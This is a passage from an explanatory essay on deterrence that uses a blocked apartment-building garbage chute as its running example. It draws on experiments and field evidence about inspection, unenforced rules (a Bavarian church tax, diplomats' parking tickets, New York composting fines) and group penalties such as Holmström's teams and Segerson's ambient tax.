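Rauhut and Junker attribute this to limited strategic reasoning. Someone who does not think through how inspectors will react to a larger punishment sees only that stealing has become more dangerous. Their computer simulations fitted the results best when the simulated people both misjudged what others were doing and chose partly at random. The equilibrium is demanding because it requires people to know each other's payoffs and, since it leaves each player indifferent, gives nobody a positive reason to stick to the right percentages.

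A later experiment, reported in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut, 2015), varied the inspectors' incentives. The 200 participants stole less when inspectors had more to gain, as the theory predicts, but inspectors also inspected more, which it does not predict. In both experiments, people responded to the other side's payoffs and, contrary to the theory, to their own. This suggests that a larger fine would reduce misuse of the chute somewhat if the manager sometimes inspected, and that giving the manager a stronger reason to inspect would also help.

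More recent evidence casts doubt on the idea that enforcers try less hard to detect violations when penalties are high. In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) put 675 participants into groups of three. One member could take almost €9 that would otherwise go to the German Red Cross. Another chose the probability of detecting this, from 25 to 85 per cent, with higher probabilities costing more. When a participant chose the penalty, higher penalties went with higher detection probabilities. When a computer drew the penalty at random, there was no such relationship.

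The experiment shows that people who care enough to set a harsh penalty may also care enough to enforce it. It was not a strict test of Tsebelis's argument, because enforcers earned nothing from a catch, and purely selfish ones would always have chosen the minimum detection rate of 25 per cent. Taking became less common as the penalty rose, but even people facing the smallest penalty had at least a 25 per cent chance of being caught.

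### When residents misjudge the risk

Residents act on their estimate of p, the chance of being fined, which may be wrong. In Heerlen they seem to have underestimated it. Officers searched about a quarter of the dumped bags and found enough evidence for a fine in slightly under a fifth of those, which makes p about 5 per cent and the expected penalty €4.50. Using the container properly cost €1 and took a little effort. The model therefore predicts that nobody would dump a bag, but about 5 per cent of bags were dumped.

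To make enforcement more visible, the officers put bright orange labels on the bags they had searched at 28 of the 56 sites, chosen at random from matched pairs. The labels read "Found by law enforcement. Fine: minimally 90 euros." Over five weeks, dumping fell by about 30 per cent relative to the unlabelled sites, although the estimate was imprecise. The drop was 55 per cent in weeks when the officers labelled around 40 per cent of the bags, and there was no detectable drop in weeks when they labelled only 10 per cent. The effect seemed to fade once the labelling stopped.

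Some of the difference probably came from people taking their bags to unlabelled sites nearby, so these figures may overstate how much dumping the labels prevented. The labels barely affected other kinds of waste, such as discarded furniture. Dur and Vollaard found no fine for such items in the officers' records, and point out that the chance of getting caught dumping one was close to zero. Someone who puts an oversized box in a chute is also unlikely to be caught, unless the box has an address label.

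A new sign in a building without enforcement can create the opposite mistake. Residents may assume that the board has installed a camera or plans to make an example of somebody. If they estimate p at more than 2.2 per cent, they comply for a while, even though the true p is zero. Dur and Vollaard warn that where people overestimate enforcement, drawing attention to its true level could increase violations.

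How long the mistake lasts depends on how firmly residents hold it and what they see. A resident might start by putting p at 5 per cent, as confidently as if they had seen one fine in 20 cases of misuse. After n more cases without a fine, a reasonable estimate of p is 1/(20 + n), which falls below 2.2 per cent after 26 cases, or about six months if the chute blocks weekly. A resident who saw the sign as only a guess about enforcement would change their mind sooner.

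Somebody has to break the rule before households can learn from experience that the fine is not collected. Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, point out that people learn from avoiding punishment as well as from receiving it, and from other people's experiences as well as their own. Neighbours can therefore learn from a few sceptics who block the chute and are not fined. But they may not notice, since fines are usually private. In Heerlen, a fine arrived by post two weeks after officers had visited the offender's home, so people nearby had little way of knowing about it.

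Still, news of enforcement spreads. Rincke and Traxler (2011), in *Enforcement Spillovers*, studied households that evaded television licence fees. They used snowfall to isolate differences in local inspections that were unrelated to evasion. For every three households that inspectors caught, one more household nearby started to comply without being inspected.

People can also learn that enforcement has stopped. *Challenges for the smoking ban in Israeli pubs and bars* quotes an owner who asked the city to send inspectors when the ban was new. The city began to ignore the calls, "so we stopped calling". Another owner, whose bar was near city hall, said inspectors enforced the ban mainly there because they started and finished their rounds at that bar. So two people under the same law could reasonably hold very different beliefs about p.

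Posting a larger fine may do little to change how likely people think they are to be caught. In the experiment by Friehe and colleagues, potential takers stated how likely they thought detection was at each level of penalty. Roughly a third expected detection to be more likely at higher penalties, a third expected it to be less likely, and the rest saw no clear relationship. On average, their estimates hardly changed with the penalty.

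### Certainty and severity

In the simplest version of Becker's model, doubling the probability of punishment, p, has the same effect as doubling the fine, F. Research on crime suggests otherwise. The criminologist Nagin reviews this research in *Deterrence* and concludes that the certainty of being caught deters more effectively than the severity of the punishment. Tyler (2024) likewise ranks the likelihood of punishment first, its speed second and its severity last. According to the US National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), even draconian punishment is ineffective if offenders see only a slim chance of getting caught.

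Some of the best evidence on how the certainty of punishment affects crime comes from sudden changes in policing. Nagin recounts that German soldiers arrested the entire Danish police force in September 1944, leaving no one to enforce the legal penalties. Street crimes such as robbery, which depend on whether police are visibly present, then rose sharply, while fraud rose less.

The evidence against severity as a deterrent is less relevant to a chute, because much of it concerns adding years to already long prison sentences. Nagin thinks that increasing short sentences does deter, and he describes a randomised trial in which the imminent threat of a short jail term was a powerful incentive to pay overdue fines. Certain punishment deters only if it is unpleasant. In a master's thesis, Wieclawski (2024) notes that the few laboratory experiments on the question generally find the size of the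 fine more important than the probability of paying it, contrary to most studies of actual crime.

Mears and Stafford object to comparing certainty and severity in isolation, because every punishment has some degree of certainty, severity and speed, and each may change the effect of the others. Researchers have usually studied one at a time. Greater severity might deter on average and still achieve almost nothing where certainty is low. The product p × F shows part of this, since an extra $100 on the fine adds $10 to the expected penalty when p is 10 per cent and nothing when p is zero. Mears and Stafford also consider it unclear under what conditions legal punishments deter at all.

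Becker explained the greater effect of certainty by saying that offenders like risk. Nagin's explanation, which fits an apartment building better, is that getting caught has bad consequences besides the penalty, such as the disapproval of family and friends. Suppose a resident would pay $100 to avoid the embarrassment of being identified as the person who blocked the chute. With a $200 fine, the expected cost of misuse is p × $300. Doubling the fine raises it to p × $500, while doubling p raises it to p × $600. Embarrassment makes the sign a stronger deterrent only if the manager sometimes identifies people, because a resident who is never identified is neither fined nor embarrassed.

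## What people did when rules went unenforced

Deterrence is hard to study outside the laboratory because officials rarely admit that they never check, and most people who break a rule leave no record of it. Three exceptions are a Bavarian church tax, diplomats' parking tickets in New York, and New York's composting rule. In each case, the rule formally applied, people knew or could find out that it wasn't enforced, and there are records of what they did.

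### A tax that nobody audited

Members of Germany's large churches pay a church tax through the state tax office. In some regions they also owe a second, much smaller tax directly to their church district. Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues studied this local tax in *Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance* (2014), looking at Protestants in a metropolitan area of Bavaria, where members owe €5 to €100 a year depending on income. Every May the district sends them a letter asking them to work out what they owe and transfer it by September. The district can legally compare payments with state income tax records, which would reveal every underpayment, but it had never done so.

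The researchers made that comparison themselves for 35,603 people, so they knew what each person owed and paid. Because p, the probability of being caught and charged, was zero for this tax, the standard model predicts that nobody pays. The table shows what people who received the district's usual letter did in 2012.

| Payment | Share of taxpayers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
| Something, but less than they owed | 6% |
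| Exactly what they owed | 12% |
| More than they owed | 9% |

About 21 per cent paid at least what they owed. J-PAL's *The Role of Extrinsic and Intrinsic Motivations for Tax Compliance in Germany*, which summarises a 2015 version of the research, gives the same figure and reports that 92 per cent of those who underpaid sent nothing.

People also tended to behave the same way each year. Those who underpaid in 2011 had underpaid in 2.8 of the previous three years on average, while those who paid in full had done so in 2.1 of those years. The 21 per cent were therefore mostly regular payers rather than people who happened to remember the letter that year.

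Religious devotion seems unlikely to explain much of this. J-PAL notes that fewer than 9 per cent of eligible members attended services in these parishes. Social pressure is not an obvious explanation either, because the district kept payments private. Anyone who objected strongly to the tax could leave the church, but only about 1 per cent of members left each year.

A simpler explanation would be that the payers wrongly believed the district might check. To test this, Dwenger and colleagues randomly assigned members to receive either the usual letter or one of 12 alternatives. The first alternative only shortened the letter and put the legal obligation, the deadline and the table of amounts on the front page. It reduced the odds of underpaying, relative to paying exactly, by about 29 per cent, so some of the apparent free-riding had evidently been inattention or confusion.

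The other 11 letters added a paragraph to the short one. In one of them, the church stated that it did not verify members' own income assessments. The share of people who underpaid did not detectably change, although compliance should have fallen if fear of an audit had been sustaining it. Those who had paid in full the year before behaved much as before. Only the previous year's underpayers reacted, and the share of their tax that they withheld rose by just 1.4 per cent.

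### What announced audits changed

Three more letters said the church would check 10, 20 or 50 per cent of members. Compared with the letter ruling out checks, they reduced the odds of underpaying, relative to paying exactly what was owed, by about 24 per cent. They had no detectable effect on people who already paid in full, and there was no sign that threats made honest people feel distrusted and less willing to comply, as some researchers worry they do.

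Even so, most of the previous year's underpayers ignored the announcements. On average, the share of their tax that they withheld fell by only about 3 per cent. The deterrence model can explain this small response if they expected no penalty for being caught. The letters named no penalty, and the church imposed none. Someone who cares only about the average outcome will pay a €50 tax to avoid a 10 per cent chance of an audit only if being caught would cost more than €500. With a 50 per cent chance, it would have to cost more than €100. People who expected only a bill for the missing €50 had no reason to pay in advance.

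Dwenger and colleagues detected no difference between the effects of the 10, 20 and 50 per cent letters, which is harder to explain with the model. They suggest that recipients reacted to the general message that the church was becoming stricter, not to the percentage. A building's residents may react to a sign about enforcement in the same way.

People did calculate when the letter made it easy. In one version, the church said it would check half of those who paid €10 or less and nobody who paid more. Payments of €10 or less became much rarer, and payments just above €10 much more common. A member who owed €70 could avoid an audit by paying slightly more than €10. This is the behaviour Becker's model predicts, and it shows that people can use a badly designed threat to work out the cheapest way to avoid an audit.

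### A duty to pay the exact amount

A fifth of members paid in full even though they had no penalty to fear, and Dwenger and colleagues found a clue to why in the amounts. Payments clustered sharply at exactly what each person owed, even among people who had just read that nobody would check. Someone who gives because it feels good to support the parish might choose any sum, and would have no particular reason to match the legal amount.

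The researchers took this as evidence of a duty to comply, a special satisfaction people get from doing exactly what the law requires. They also considered guilt as an explanation. If people felt guilty about any shortfall, those who would otherwise pay slightly too little would top up their payment, leaving few payments just below the amount owed but no similar gap just above it. The researchers found gaps on both sides.

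The evidence that people paid out of duty is good but not conclusive, because a member who wanted to give something but had no strong view about how much could pay the amount the letter listed for their income. The researchers' best reply is that only 2 to 5 per cent of people typically respond to charity appeals, far fewer than paid this tax in full, so the legal obligation probably mattered. Their published article, *Extrinsic and intrinsic motivations for tax compliance* (Dwenger, Kleven and colleagues, 2016), is more cautious than the working paper. It concludes that a duty to comply "may" account for a significant fraction of the voluntary payments.

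Rewards had opposite effects on different people. Some letters offered members who paid at least €5 a small chance of winning a cash prize, public thanks in a local newspaper, or both. Members who had been paying in full increased their overpayments, while those who had underpaid paid even less. Dwenger and colleagues think the offers made a compulsory tax look voluntary, which encouraged generous members to give more and gave the others an excuse to pay less.

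### Threats and moral appeals by post

Letters that stressed the tax's benefits to the parish, or mentioned how much other people paid, had little effect in Bavaria. Fellner, Sausgruber and Traxler (2013), in *Testing Enforcement Strategies in the Field*, had already found much the same for Austrian television licence fees. They worked with the agency that collects the fees to vary its letters to more than 50,000 households it suspected of evasion.

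Sending households a letter of any kind substantially increased the number that registered to pay. A letter that stressed the high risk of detection and its legal consequences increased registrations further. Adding a moral appeal to the standard letter had no further effect, and adding information that most other households complied had none on average. That information did increase registrations in municipalities where people believed evasion was common, presumably because they hadn't known that most households complied.

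The threat worked here in a system where real inspectors visited homes and collected money. That also makes the experiment a hard test of moral appeals. Every letter, including the moral one, came from an authority that had evidently noticed the household, so the appeal had to increase compliance beyond what this implied threat achieved. The Bavarian letters better show what a moral appeal achieves when nobody enforces the rule, and they had little effect. But both experiments sent their appeals to people at home, about a payment that nobody else would see, so they do not rule out a stronger effect where neighbours can watch one another.

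### Diplomats and their parking tickets

Unlike the church tax authority, which chose not to look for offenders, New York's parking authorities knew whose cars were breaking the rules. The city ticketed officials at United Nations missions, but for years diplomatic immunity protected those officials from having to pay. Fisman and Miguel (2007), in *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement*, used the ticket records to compare diplomats from almost 150 countries. Between late 1997 and the end of 2002, the diplomats left more than 150,000 tickets unpaid, worth over $18 million.

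Diplomats parking in Manhattan, where spaces are scarce, all faced the same expected fine of zero. Kuwait's mission accumulated about 250 unpaid tickets per diplomat per year and Egypt's about 140, while the missions of Norway, Sweden and Canada accumulated none. If diplomats had cared only about their own convenience, those from every country would have parked illegally whenever it suited them.

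Diplomats from countries that survey-based indices rated as more corrupt left more tickets unpaid. Fisman and Miguel concluded that diplomats had brought norms about obeying rules with them from home. But an ambassador who made staff settle their tickets could also keep a mission's count at zero, and the staff would then be responding to their employer's enforcement rather than their own conscience. Home-country corruption was also an imperfect predictor, since Colombia's diplomats had no unpaid tickets despite corruption at home.

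In late 2002 the city gained the power to take diplomatic plates away from cars with unpaid tickets, and the US government could deduct unpaid fines from a country's aid. Unpaid tickets fell by almost 98 per cent. There was no comparison group of diplomats who kept their immunity, but it is hard to think of another cause for such a large and sudden drop. The records don't separate the effect of better parking from that of diplomats paying their tickets. Either way, people who had ignored the rule for years stopped doing so once they faced these penalties.

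The period before 2002 suggests that identifying people who misuse the chute may not stop them if they are never charged. Kuwait's diplomats received a ticket for every recorded offence and kept offending. The period after 2002 is encouraging only for a building that can already tell who misused the chute, because the city could already identify cars by their licence plates and only had to change its policy to raise p from zero.

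### Composting fines that stopped and started

New York's composting rule requires every household to separate food scraps and yard waste from the rest of its trash. If a household doesn't, the city fines the building's owner. Homeowners who don't sort their own waste therefore pay the fine themselves, while tenants in an apartment block who don't sort theirs pay nothing unless the owner finds a way to pass the fine on.

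Gothamist's *Composting in NYC is still low* (2026) describes a seven-unit building in Queens where Jose Zapata, a 78-year-old tenant, went through the bins to separate his neighbours' food waste from their bottles and cardboard. He did it as a favour to the superintendent, who wanted to avoid a fine. "I shouldn't have to be the one recycling it for them," he said.

Composting became mandatory across New York City in October 2024, with only warnings for the first six months. On 1 April 2025, the Department of Sanitation began issuing fines, from $25 for a first violation in a small building to $300 for repeated violations in a large one. On 18 April, the mayor's administration ordered inspectors to stop fining most buildings for the rest of the year (Quigley, 2025). They could still fine buildings with more than 30 units, but only after repeated warnings. The mayor's office said that all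 fines would resume in 2026 (Luces, 2025, *NYC pauses fines on this service just weeks after enforcement*).

Dougherty (2026) reports in *Curbside Composting*, written for the city's Independent Budget Office, that DSNY issued 4,259 violations in April 2025, at an average of $38 each, and then no more than 40 a month for the rest of the year. Weekly collections of organic waste rose by 192 per cent over four weeks in April, levelled off in May, and fell by 27 per cent between late April and late September. These figures imply about 900 tons a week before the fines, 2,650 at the end of April and 1,900 in late September. Most of the increase therefore lasted at least five months after DSNY cut back on fines.

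#### Was it the fines or the leaves?

People also clear their gardens in spring, so some of the April increase would have happened anyway. Dougherty considers this effect negligible because collections had risen only slightly in previous Aprils. American Recycler (2026) reports that collections in the fourth week of April 2025 were up 500 per cent on the year before. That comparison overstates the effect of the fines, since the programme had not yet reached the whole city in April 2024. *New York City Residential Curbside Organics Program* (MacBride, 2024) covers weekly collections in only 35 of the 59 sanitation districts in the year to June 2024.

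DSNY's *Monthly Report* (2026) allows a better check because it lists the tonnage collected each month alongside the figure for a year earlier. The reporting months seem to vary in length, but dividing the tonnage of organic waste by that of ordinary trash, which DSNY calls refuse, largely corrects for this.

| Month | Organic waste per 100 tons of refuse, 2025 | Organic waste per 100 tons of refuse, 2026 |
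|---|---|---|
| February | 2.2 tons | 3.4 tons |
| March | 2.6 tons | 4.1 tons |
| April | 4.8 tons | 4.2 tons |
| May | 5.8 tons | 4.8 tons |

The ratio rose by over 80 per cent between March and April 2025, but by only 1 per cent between the same months of 2026, so an ordinary spring does not seem to produce a jump like the one in 2025. Figures from Manhattan, which has few private gardens, also suggest that the season does not explain the jump. DSNY collected 1.8 tons of organic waste there per 100 tons of refuse in March 2025 and 2.6 tons in April, an increase of almost half.

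Yard waste probably made the citywide jump larger. BioCycle's *NYC's Residential Organics Capture Rate Increases In Spring 2025* (2025) reports that Samantha MacBride, a former research director at the department, found the share of one- and two-unit homes to be by far the strongest predictor of how well a district did. These homes have gardens, but they are also where the person who sorts the waste is most likely to pay the fine. The department does not publish separate figures for food and yard waste, so nobody can tell how much each factor mattered.

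#### Why collections stayed up

Collections continued to climb for several weeks after the suspension. Some owners may not have heard about it, and others may have expected the fines to return in January. By then many households also had a brown bin and a routine, and composting takes less effort once the bin is set up. A temporary fine can therefore have a lasting effect even on people who care only about their own convenience.

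Dougherty also thinks that most properties kept composting once they had started. Later figures support this. Wallace (2026), in *New York City nearly doubles curbside organics capture*, reports that the programme collected 72.5 per cent more material in the year to June 2026 than in the year before, although the city issued few fines for most of that time. Part of the increase came from a full year of citywide service, because composting did not become mandatory everywhere until three months into the earlier year.

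Habit is less useful for keeping oversized boxes out of a chute. Residents sort food scraps every day, but most households have an oversized box only occasionally. Many would have none to throw away during a few weeks of enforcement, so they would get no practice in carrying one downstairs.

#### The fines return

In January and February 2026 DSNY issued only about seven composting fines a day, compared with 237 a day in April 2025. But on 29 April, Tanney (2026) reported in *Bronx leads New York City in composting violations as enforcement ramps up* that the department had issued nearly 7,000 tickets, about 80 per cent of them in the previous two and a half weeks. That is more than in all of April 2025. Dougherty had predicted that full enforcement would probably increase collections substantially, and the sanitation commissioner told Gothamist that he also expected an increase.

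The surge in tickets was not followed by a comparable rise in organic waste collection. DSNY collected 11 per cent less organic waste in April 2026 than in April 2025, and 17 per cent less in May than a year earlier. May is the fairer test because the surge began only in mid-April. The ratio of organic waste to refuse rose that month, from 4.2 to 4.8, but it had risen by more in May 2025, when the fines were suspended.

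One reason may be that the people easiest to persuade had already started composting. In March 2026, before the surge, DSNY was collecting 62 per cent more than a year earlier. Those who still did not compost had already ignored one round of fines, or lived in buildings where the fine never reached them.

The department was also looking in different places. Its spokesman told Gothamist that inspectors were searching bags mostly in high-density areas where they saw no sign of composting. An apartment block that starts composting adds kitchen scraps but few leaves, so it would barely raise the tonnage. The boroughs' figures suggest that yard waste did contribute to the decline. Between April 2025 and April 2026, collections fell by 34 per cent on Staten Island, where many people live in houses, but rose by 6 per cent in Manhattan. Yet Manhattan's ratio of organic waste to refuse was slightly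 lower in April 2026 than in March, so the new tickets had no visible effect there either, at least at first.

Publicity may have mattered more than the tickets. The fines of 2025 followed six months of warnings, mailings and visits to small buildings. There was an advertising campaign in 2026, but no major announcement that full enforcement had resumed as of Dougherty's report in April. MacBride found that districts where inspectors wrote more tickets in 2025 did not compost significantly more than others, and she concluded that awareness of enforcement changed behaviour more than the fines did. Her comparison would not show an effect of the tickets if inspectors wrote more of them where people composted least. But her conclusion fits the Bavarian finding that people responded to the announcement of audits and not to the stated probability of being audited.

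Owners also had reason to doubt the city, which had spent six months warning them about fines and then withdrew most of the fines in less than three weeks. An owner who remembered this could reasonably wait to see whether the new fines would last. Floodlight's *Is New York City getting its composting program right?* attributes low participation to inconsistent enforcement and to poor education and outreach. Lost credibility and the other explanations all predict a weaker response the second time, so the figures cannot distinguish between them.

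### How wrong is the prediction of zero?

A fifth of Bavarian church members paid their church tax in full without enforcement, and some diplomatic missions had no unpaid parking tickets. Taken literally, the standard model predicts that nobody would pay the tax and that every mission would have many unpaid tickets. At least in Bavaria, overestimating the risk of punishment does not explain why people complied.

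The model explains much better what most people did and what changes their behaviour. Nearly three quarters of the church members paid nothing. Most missions left tickets unpaid when penalties were not enforced, but almost none did under enforcement. New York's composting figures are harder to interpret, but even the highest were low. MacBride estimated that the city captured 10.4 per cent of its compostable waste in May 2025, and BioCycle (2026) put the figure at around 9 per cent in August 2026.

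None of these percentages applies directly to a building. Paying a €50 tax is a bigger burden than carrying a box downstairs, and the diplomats' behavior shows that groups with the same incentives can act very differently. A board can't know in advance whether its residents will act more like the Norwegian mission or the Kuwaiti one.

The benefit of partial compliance also depends on the resource. If a fifth of members pay the church tax, the church collects roughly a fifth of the money. In the running example, if 20 of the 100 households carried their boxes down and the other 80 did not, each household's share of the repairs would fall from $60 to $48. But if one large box is enough to block the chute, most of that saving may disappear, and the restraint of the 20 will be hard to see.

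## How penalties on the whole group work and fail

A manager who can't tell whose box blocked the chute can still charge every resident. Whether the charge changes a selfish resident's behaviour depends on how much forcing one more box down the chute raises that resident's own bill. Charges that look alike on a monthly statement can raise it by very different amounts.

### A split bill and a flat charge

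If the board penalizes the whole group by splitting a $60 repair among 100 households, the misuser pays only $0.60. To deter a selfish resident with a $5 box, the board has to collect more from the households than the repair costs.

Suppose the board announces that every household will pay $50, on top of its share of repairs, in any month when anyone misuses the chute. Suppose also that each household has one awkward box a month. If the other 99 households all comply, a resident who forces a box down gains $4.40 but has to pay $50. But if even one of the 99 misuses the chute that month, the resident will owe the $50 anyway and will be $4.40 better off forcing the box down.

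The charge therefore deters only a resident whose own conduct decides whether it falls due. If each of the other households complies with probability q, independently of the rest, all 99 comply with probability q⁹⁹. Misuse then adds

50 × q⁹⁹

to what the resident expects to pay. This amount shrinks quickly as compliance slips.

| Chance that each other household complies | Chance that all 99 comply | Expected cost that the charge adds to misuse |
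|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | $50.00 |
| 99.9% | 91% | $45.28 |
| 99% | 37% | $18.49 |
| 98% | 14% | $6.77 |
| 97% | 4.9% | $2.45 |
| 95% | 0.6% | $0.31 |

The tipping point, where the added cost equals the $4.40 gain, is a compliance rate of about 97.6 per cent. At that rate, a resident expects between two and three of the other 99 households to misuse the chute in a given month. A selfish resident carries the box down if they expect fewer than that, and forces it if they expect more. Full compliance and general misuse are therefore both Nash equilibria, whereas with a split bill only general misuse is. But if misuse becomes general, the flat charge leaves households worse off, because each pays $50 on top of its $60 share of the repairs.

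Raising the charge lowers the tipping point only slightly. Doubling the charge to $100 lowers the point to 96.9 per cent. The board would have to charge about $706 to deter a resident who thinks each neighbour complies with probability 95 per cent, and about $149,000 if the resident puts that probability at 90 per cent.

Making the group smaller works much better. If the board knew which floor a box came from and charged only the ten households there, the tipping point would drop to 76 per cent. The board can rarely tell this from a box at the bottom of a shaft, but it can from garbage left on the floor of a compactor room.

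Households would often have to pay even in a building where almost everyone complies. If every household complies 99 per cent of the time, at least one fails to comply in 63 per cent of months. Each household then pays an average of about $32 a month in charges, although the misuse costs each household only about $0.60.

The monthly design has other weaknesses. If the chute jams on the third, residents have no further reason to hold back for the rest of the month. Movers and contractors also jam chutes. If they do so in half of all months, the charge adds at most $25 to the expected cost of misuse, and the tipping point rises to 98.3 per cent.

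Assuming that households act independently may be too pessimistic. If most misuse happens around a few holidays, for example, residents can expect full compliance more often in other months, so the charge will deter them then. But it will do little during the holidays, when the chute most needs protecting.

### Holmström's teams

The economist Bengt Holmström explained in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) why a split bill cannot solve the problem. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, describes the task as paying a team's members when only their total output is visible, not what each put in. If the members divide the output among themselves, each receives only part of what their extra work produces and so works too little.

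In the chute example, the team's output is avoided damage. The households' shares of a $60 bill must add up to $60, and a selfish resident needs a share of at least $5 to be willing to carry the box down. The board could therefore give large enough shares to at most 12 households, and at least 88 would still gain from misuse however the board divided the bill.

Holmström dropped the requirement that payments add up to the value of the output. A penalty on the whole team can then make full effort a Nash equilibrium, but the money has to leave the team. Segerson (2022) writes in *Group Incentives for Environmental Protection and Natural Resource Management* that Holmström saw this as a reason for firms to have owners or managers who are separate from the workers. She also notes that penalties triggered by a threshold have several equilibria and are vulnerable to slight mistakes. The $50 charge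 has the same problem.

A landlord can take the money out of the group, but a co-op's board may find this difficult because its residents own the building. A month's charges would bring in $5,000. If the board used this to cut everybody's next monthly fee by $50, each household would get back exactly what it had paid, and the charge would deter nobody who expected the refund. Spending the money on repairs that residents would otherwise have to fund would have much the same effect.

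Holmström's result assumes that people are indifferent to risk. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) describes an exception for people who dislike risk, a "massacre" contract that punishes all members but one when output is low. The fines can go to the member who escapes, so no money leaves the team. If that member is chosen by lot, people who are indifferent to risk lose nothing on average, but people who dislike risk will work to avoid the gamble. A residents' meeting would probably not vote for such a contract.

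### Charging everyone for every misuse

Kathleen Segerson applied Holmström's idea to water pollution in Segerson (1985), *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, a working paper that led to a journal article in 1988. A regulator can measure how much fertiliser is in a river, but it is often too expensive to find out how much came from each farm. Segerson proposed that each farm's payment should depend on the total. If x is the pollution in the river and x̄ is the target, each farm pays

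t × (x − x̄) + k

when pollution is above the target, and t × (x − x̄) otherwise. Here t is a tax on each unit of pollution and k is a fixed penalty for missing the target. When pollution is below the target, the first term is negative, so the farm receives a subsidy. A regulator can use the tax, the penalty or both, and can set different rates for different farms.

Economists call the first part an ambient tax. Each farm pays the full rate on any pollution it adds, so it has the same incentive as if it were the only polluter. An equivalent scheme for the chute, with a target of zero misuse, would replace the repair bill with a $60 charge to every household for each misuse by anyone. Each resident would then compare $5 of effort with a $60 charge, whatever the neighbours do, so compliance becomes the dominant strategy and there is no tipping point.

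A much smaller charge would deter the resident with the $5 box. The table compares three arrangements and includes each household's share of the repair bill where it still applies.

| What each household pays | Cost of misuse to the misuser if the other 99 comply | Cost of misuse to the misuser if five others misuse | Money collected if one household misuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| An equal share of repairs | $0.60 | $0.60 | $60 |
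| An equal share, plus $50 if anyone misuses the chute that month | $50.60 | $0.60 | $5,060 |
| $6 for each misuse by anybody, with no separate repair bill | $6.00 | $6.00 | $600 |

Although the $6 charge collects less than the flat $50 charge after a single misuse, it deters the resident even when several neighbours break the rule. However, the board has to count the boxes to apply it. The board can tell that the chute is blocked, but a plumber who pulls out a mass of wet cardboard may not be able to say how many households put it there.

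Habitat described a penalty at the Jackson Heights co-op of $50 for every shareholder on the floor after each infraction. This is closer to an ambient tax than to the monthly charge. If the board counted every bag and collected every charge, each extra bag would cost the person who left it another $50, whether or not the neighbours were tidy, so the standard model would predict a clean floor.

Segerson acknowledged that her scheme has practical problems. The regulator has to know what pollution costs, what preventing it costs and how each farm affects the river. The payments can also be large, because every farm pays for the same pollution. If 100 households are each charged $60 for one box, they pay $6,000 in total. A pure penalty gives nothing back to polluters who do more than their share to reduce pollution. A household that never misuses the chute pays as much as one that always does.

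A group penalty can still work when chance events affect the outcome. Rain can wash fertiliser into a river whatever the farmers do, but a careful farmer still reduces the expected tax and the probability of missing the target. Similarly, if contractors sometimes jam the chute, a resident who complies may still be charged that month, but complying makes the expected bill smaller.

### What happened in the laboratory

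Segerson's 2022 review finds that experiments broadly support the theory. Group charges can reduce pollution to the efficient level, and taxes in proportion to total pollution tend to do better than fixed penalties. Even when a group meets its target, some members often do less than their share and others make up for it. Letting members talk to each other generally helps, but under some schemes it also helps them coordinate to cut pollution too far so they can collect subsidies or avoid taxes.

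In *Collective versus Random Fining*, Alpízar, Requate and Schram (2004) tested fixed penalties on students and on managers of Costa Rican coffee mills, which pollute rivers. Participants played in pairs, and each chose to abate between zero and three units of pollution. If a pair abated fewer than four units in total, the experimenters either fined both players or picked one at random to pay. The two versions gave the same payoffs on average.

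Each version had two equilibria. If both players abated two units, they earned 74 points each and avoided the fine. If both abated one unit, they earned 47 points each. The better outcome was fragile even in a group of two. Under the shared fine, a player who dropped to one unit while the partner stayed at two lost only 2 points, but a player who stayed at two while the partner dropped to one earned 15 points less than if both had dropped. If the partner would choose either one or two units, abating two was worthwhile only if the partner was at least 88 per cent likely to do the same.

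When students played with the shared fine first, 33 to 38 per cent of pairs reached the better equilibrium in each round. The figure was 31 to 38 per cent for students who began with the random fine, and it rose to 50 to 63 per cent when they moved on to the shared fine. Experience seems to have mattered more than the type of fine. The formal test comparing the two fines when played first is unreliable because it uses identical counts for student groups of different sizes, but the percentages in each round support the same conclusion.

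The managers abated more than the efficient amount about as often as they abated less, whereas students mostly abated too little. Every manager who had to pay the random fine abated more in the remaining rounds, but only about half of the fined students did so in the next round. Residents of a building might therefore react differently from the students in most of these experiments.

*Collective and Random Fining versus Tax/Subsidy* reports a similar comparison, in which neither collective nor random fines led participants to the efficient equilibrium. Experience does not always help, as those who had played before were more inclined to abate too little. A combined tax and subsidy did better, though participants had a slight tendency to abate too much. This agrees with the calculation for the chute, where residents need to trust one another under a fixed charge but not under one that rises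 with every misuse.

### Group and individual penalties compared

None of these experiments shows whether a group penalty works better than an individual one. *Strike one hundred to educate one* (Chapkovski, 2021) compared the two directly in a public goods game. The 108 participants, all Columbia University students, played in groups of three for 15 rounds. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and the marginal per capita return was 0.5. In each round, a computer had a one-in-three chance of checking a group's contributions. Under individual penalties, anyone who had contributed 10 tokens or fewer lost 7 tokens. Under group penalties, each player lost 7 tokens if anyone in the group had contributed that little.

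In half of the treatments, players could also use peer punishment, spending a token to take two from another member of the group.

| Treatment | Average contribution under individual penalties | Average contribution under group penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Without peer punishment | 8.20 tokens | 8.06 tokens |
| With peer punishment | 11.35 tokens | 10.03 tokens |

Without peer punishment, there was no detectable difference in contributions between the two kinds of penalty. With peer punishment, people contributed less under the group penalty, but the evidence for this is weaker than it first appears because Chapkovski's test pooled contributions across all 15 rounds, and decisions by the same people in the same groups are not independent. A regression that accounted for each player's repeated decisions found no clear difference between the two kinds of penalty overall.

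A more basic limitation is that both penalties were too small to make a selfish player contribute anything. The expected fine was one third of 7 tokens, or about 2.3, but contributing 11 tokens, the smallest amount that avoided the fine, cost a player 5.5 tokens after the return from the common fund. The experiment therefore cannot show how well a group penalty works when it is larger than the cost of complying.

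It does test another reason for expecting group penalties to work. People who care about others should be more reluctant to break a rule if their neighbours will also be penalised. With the $50 charge, a resident who misuses the chute when everyone else complies costs the other 99 households a total of $4,950, in addition to their shares of the repair. Chapkovski expected that this reluctance might increase contributions, but also that cooperative players might stop cooperating after paying for other people's free-riding. Either both effects were small, or they cancelled out.

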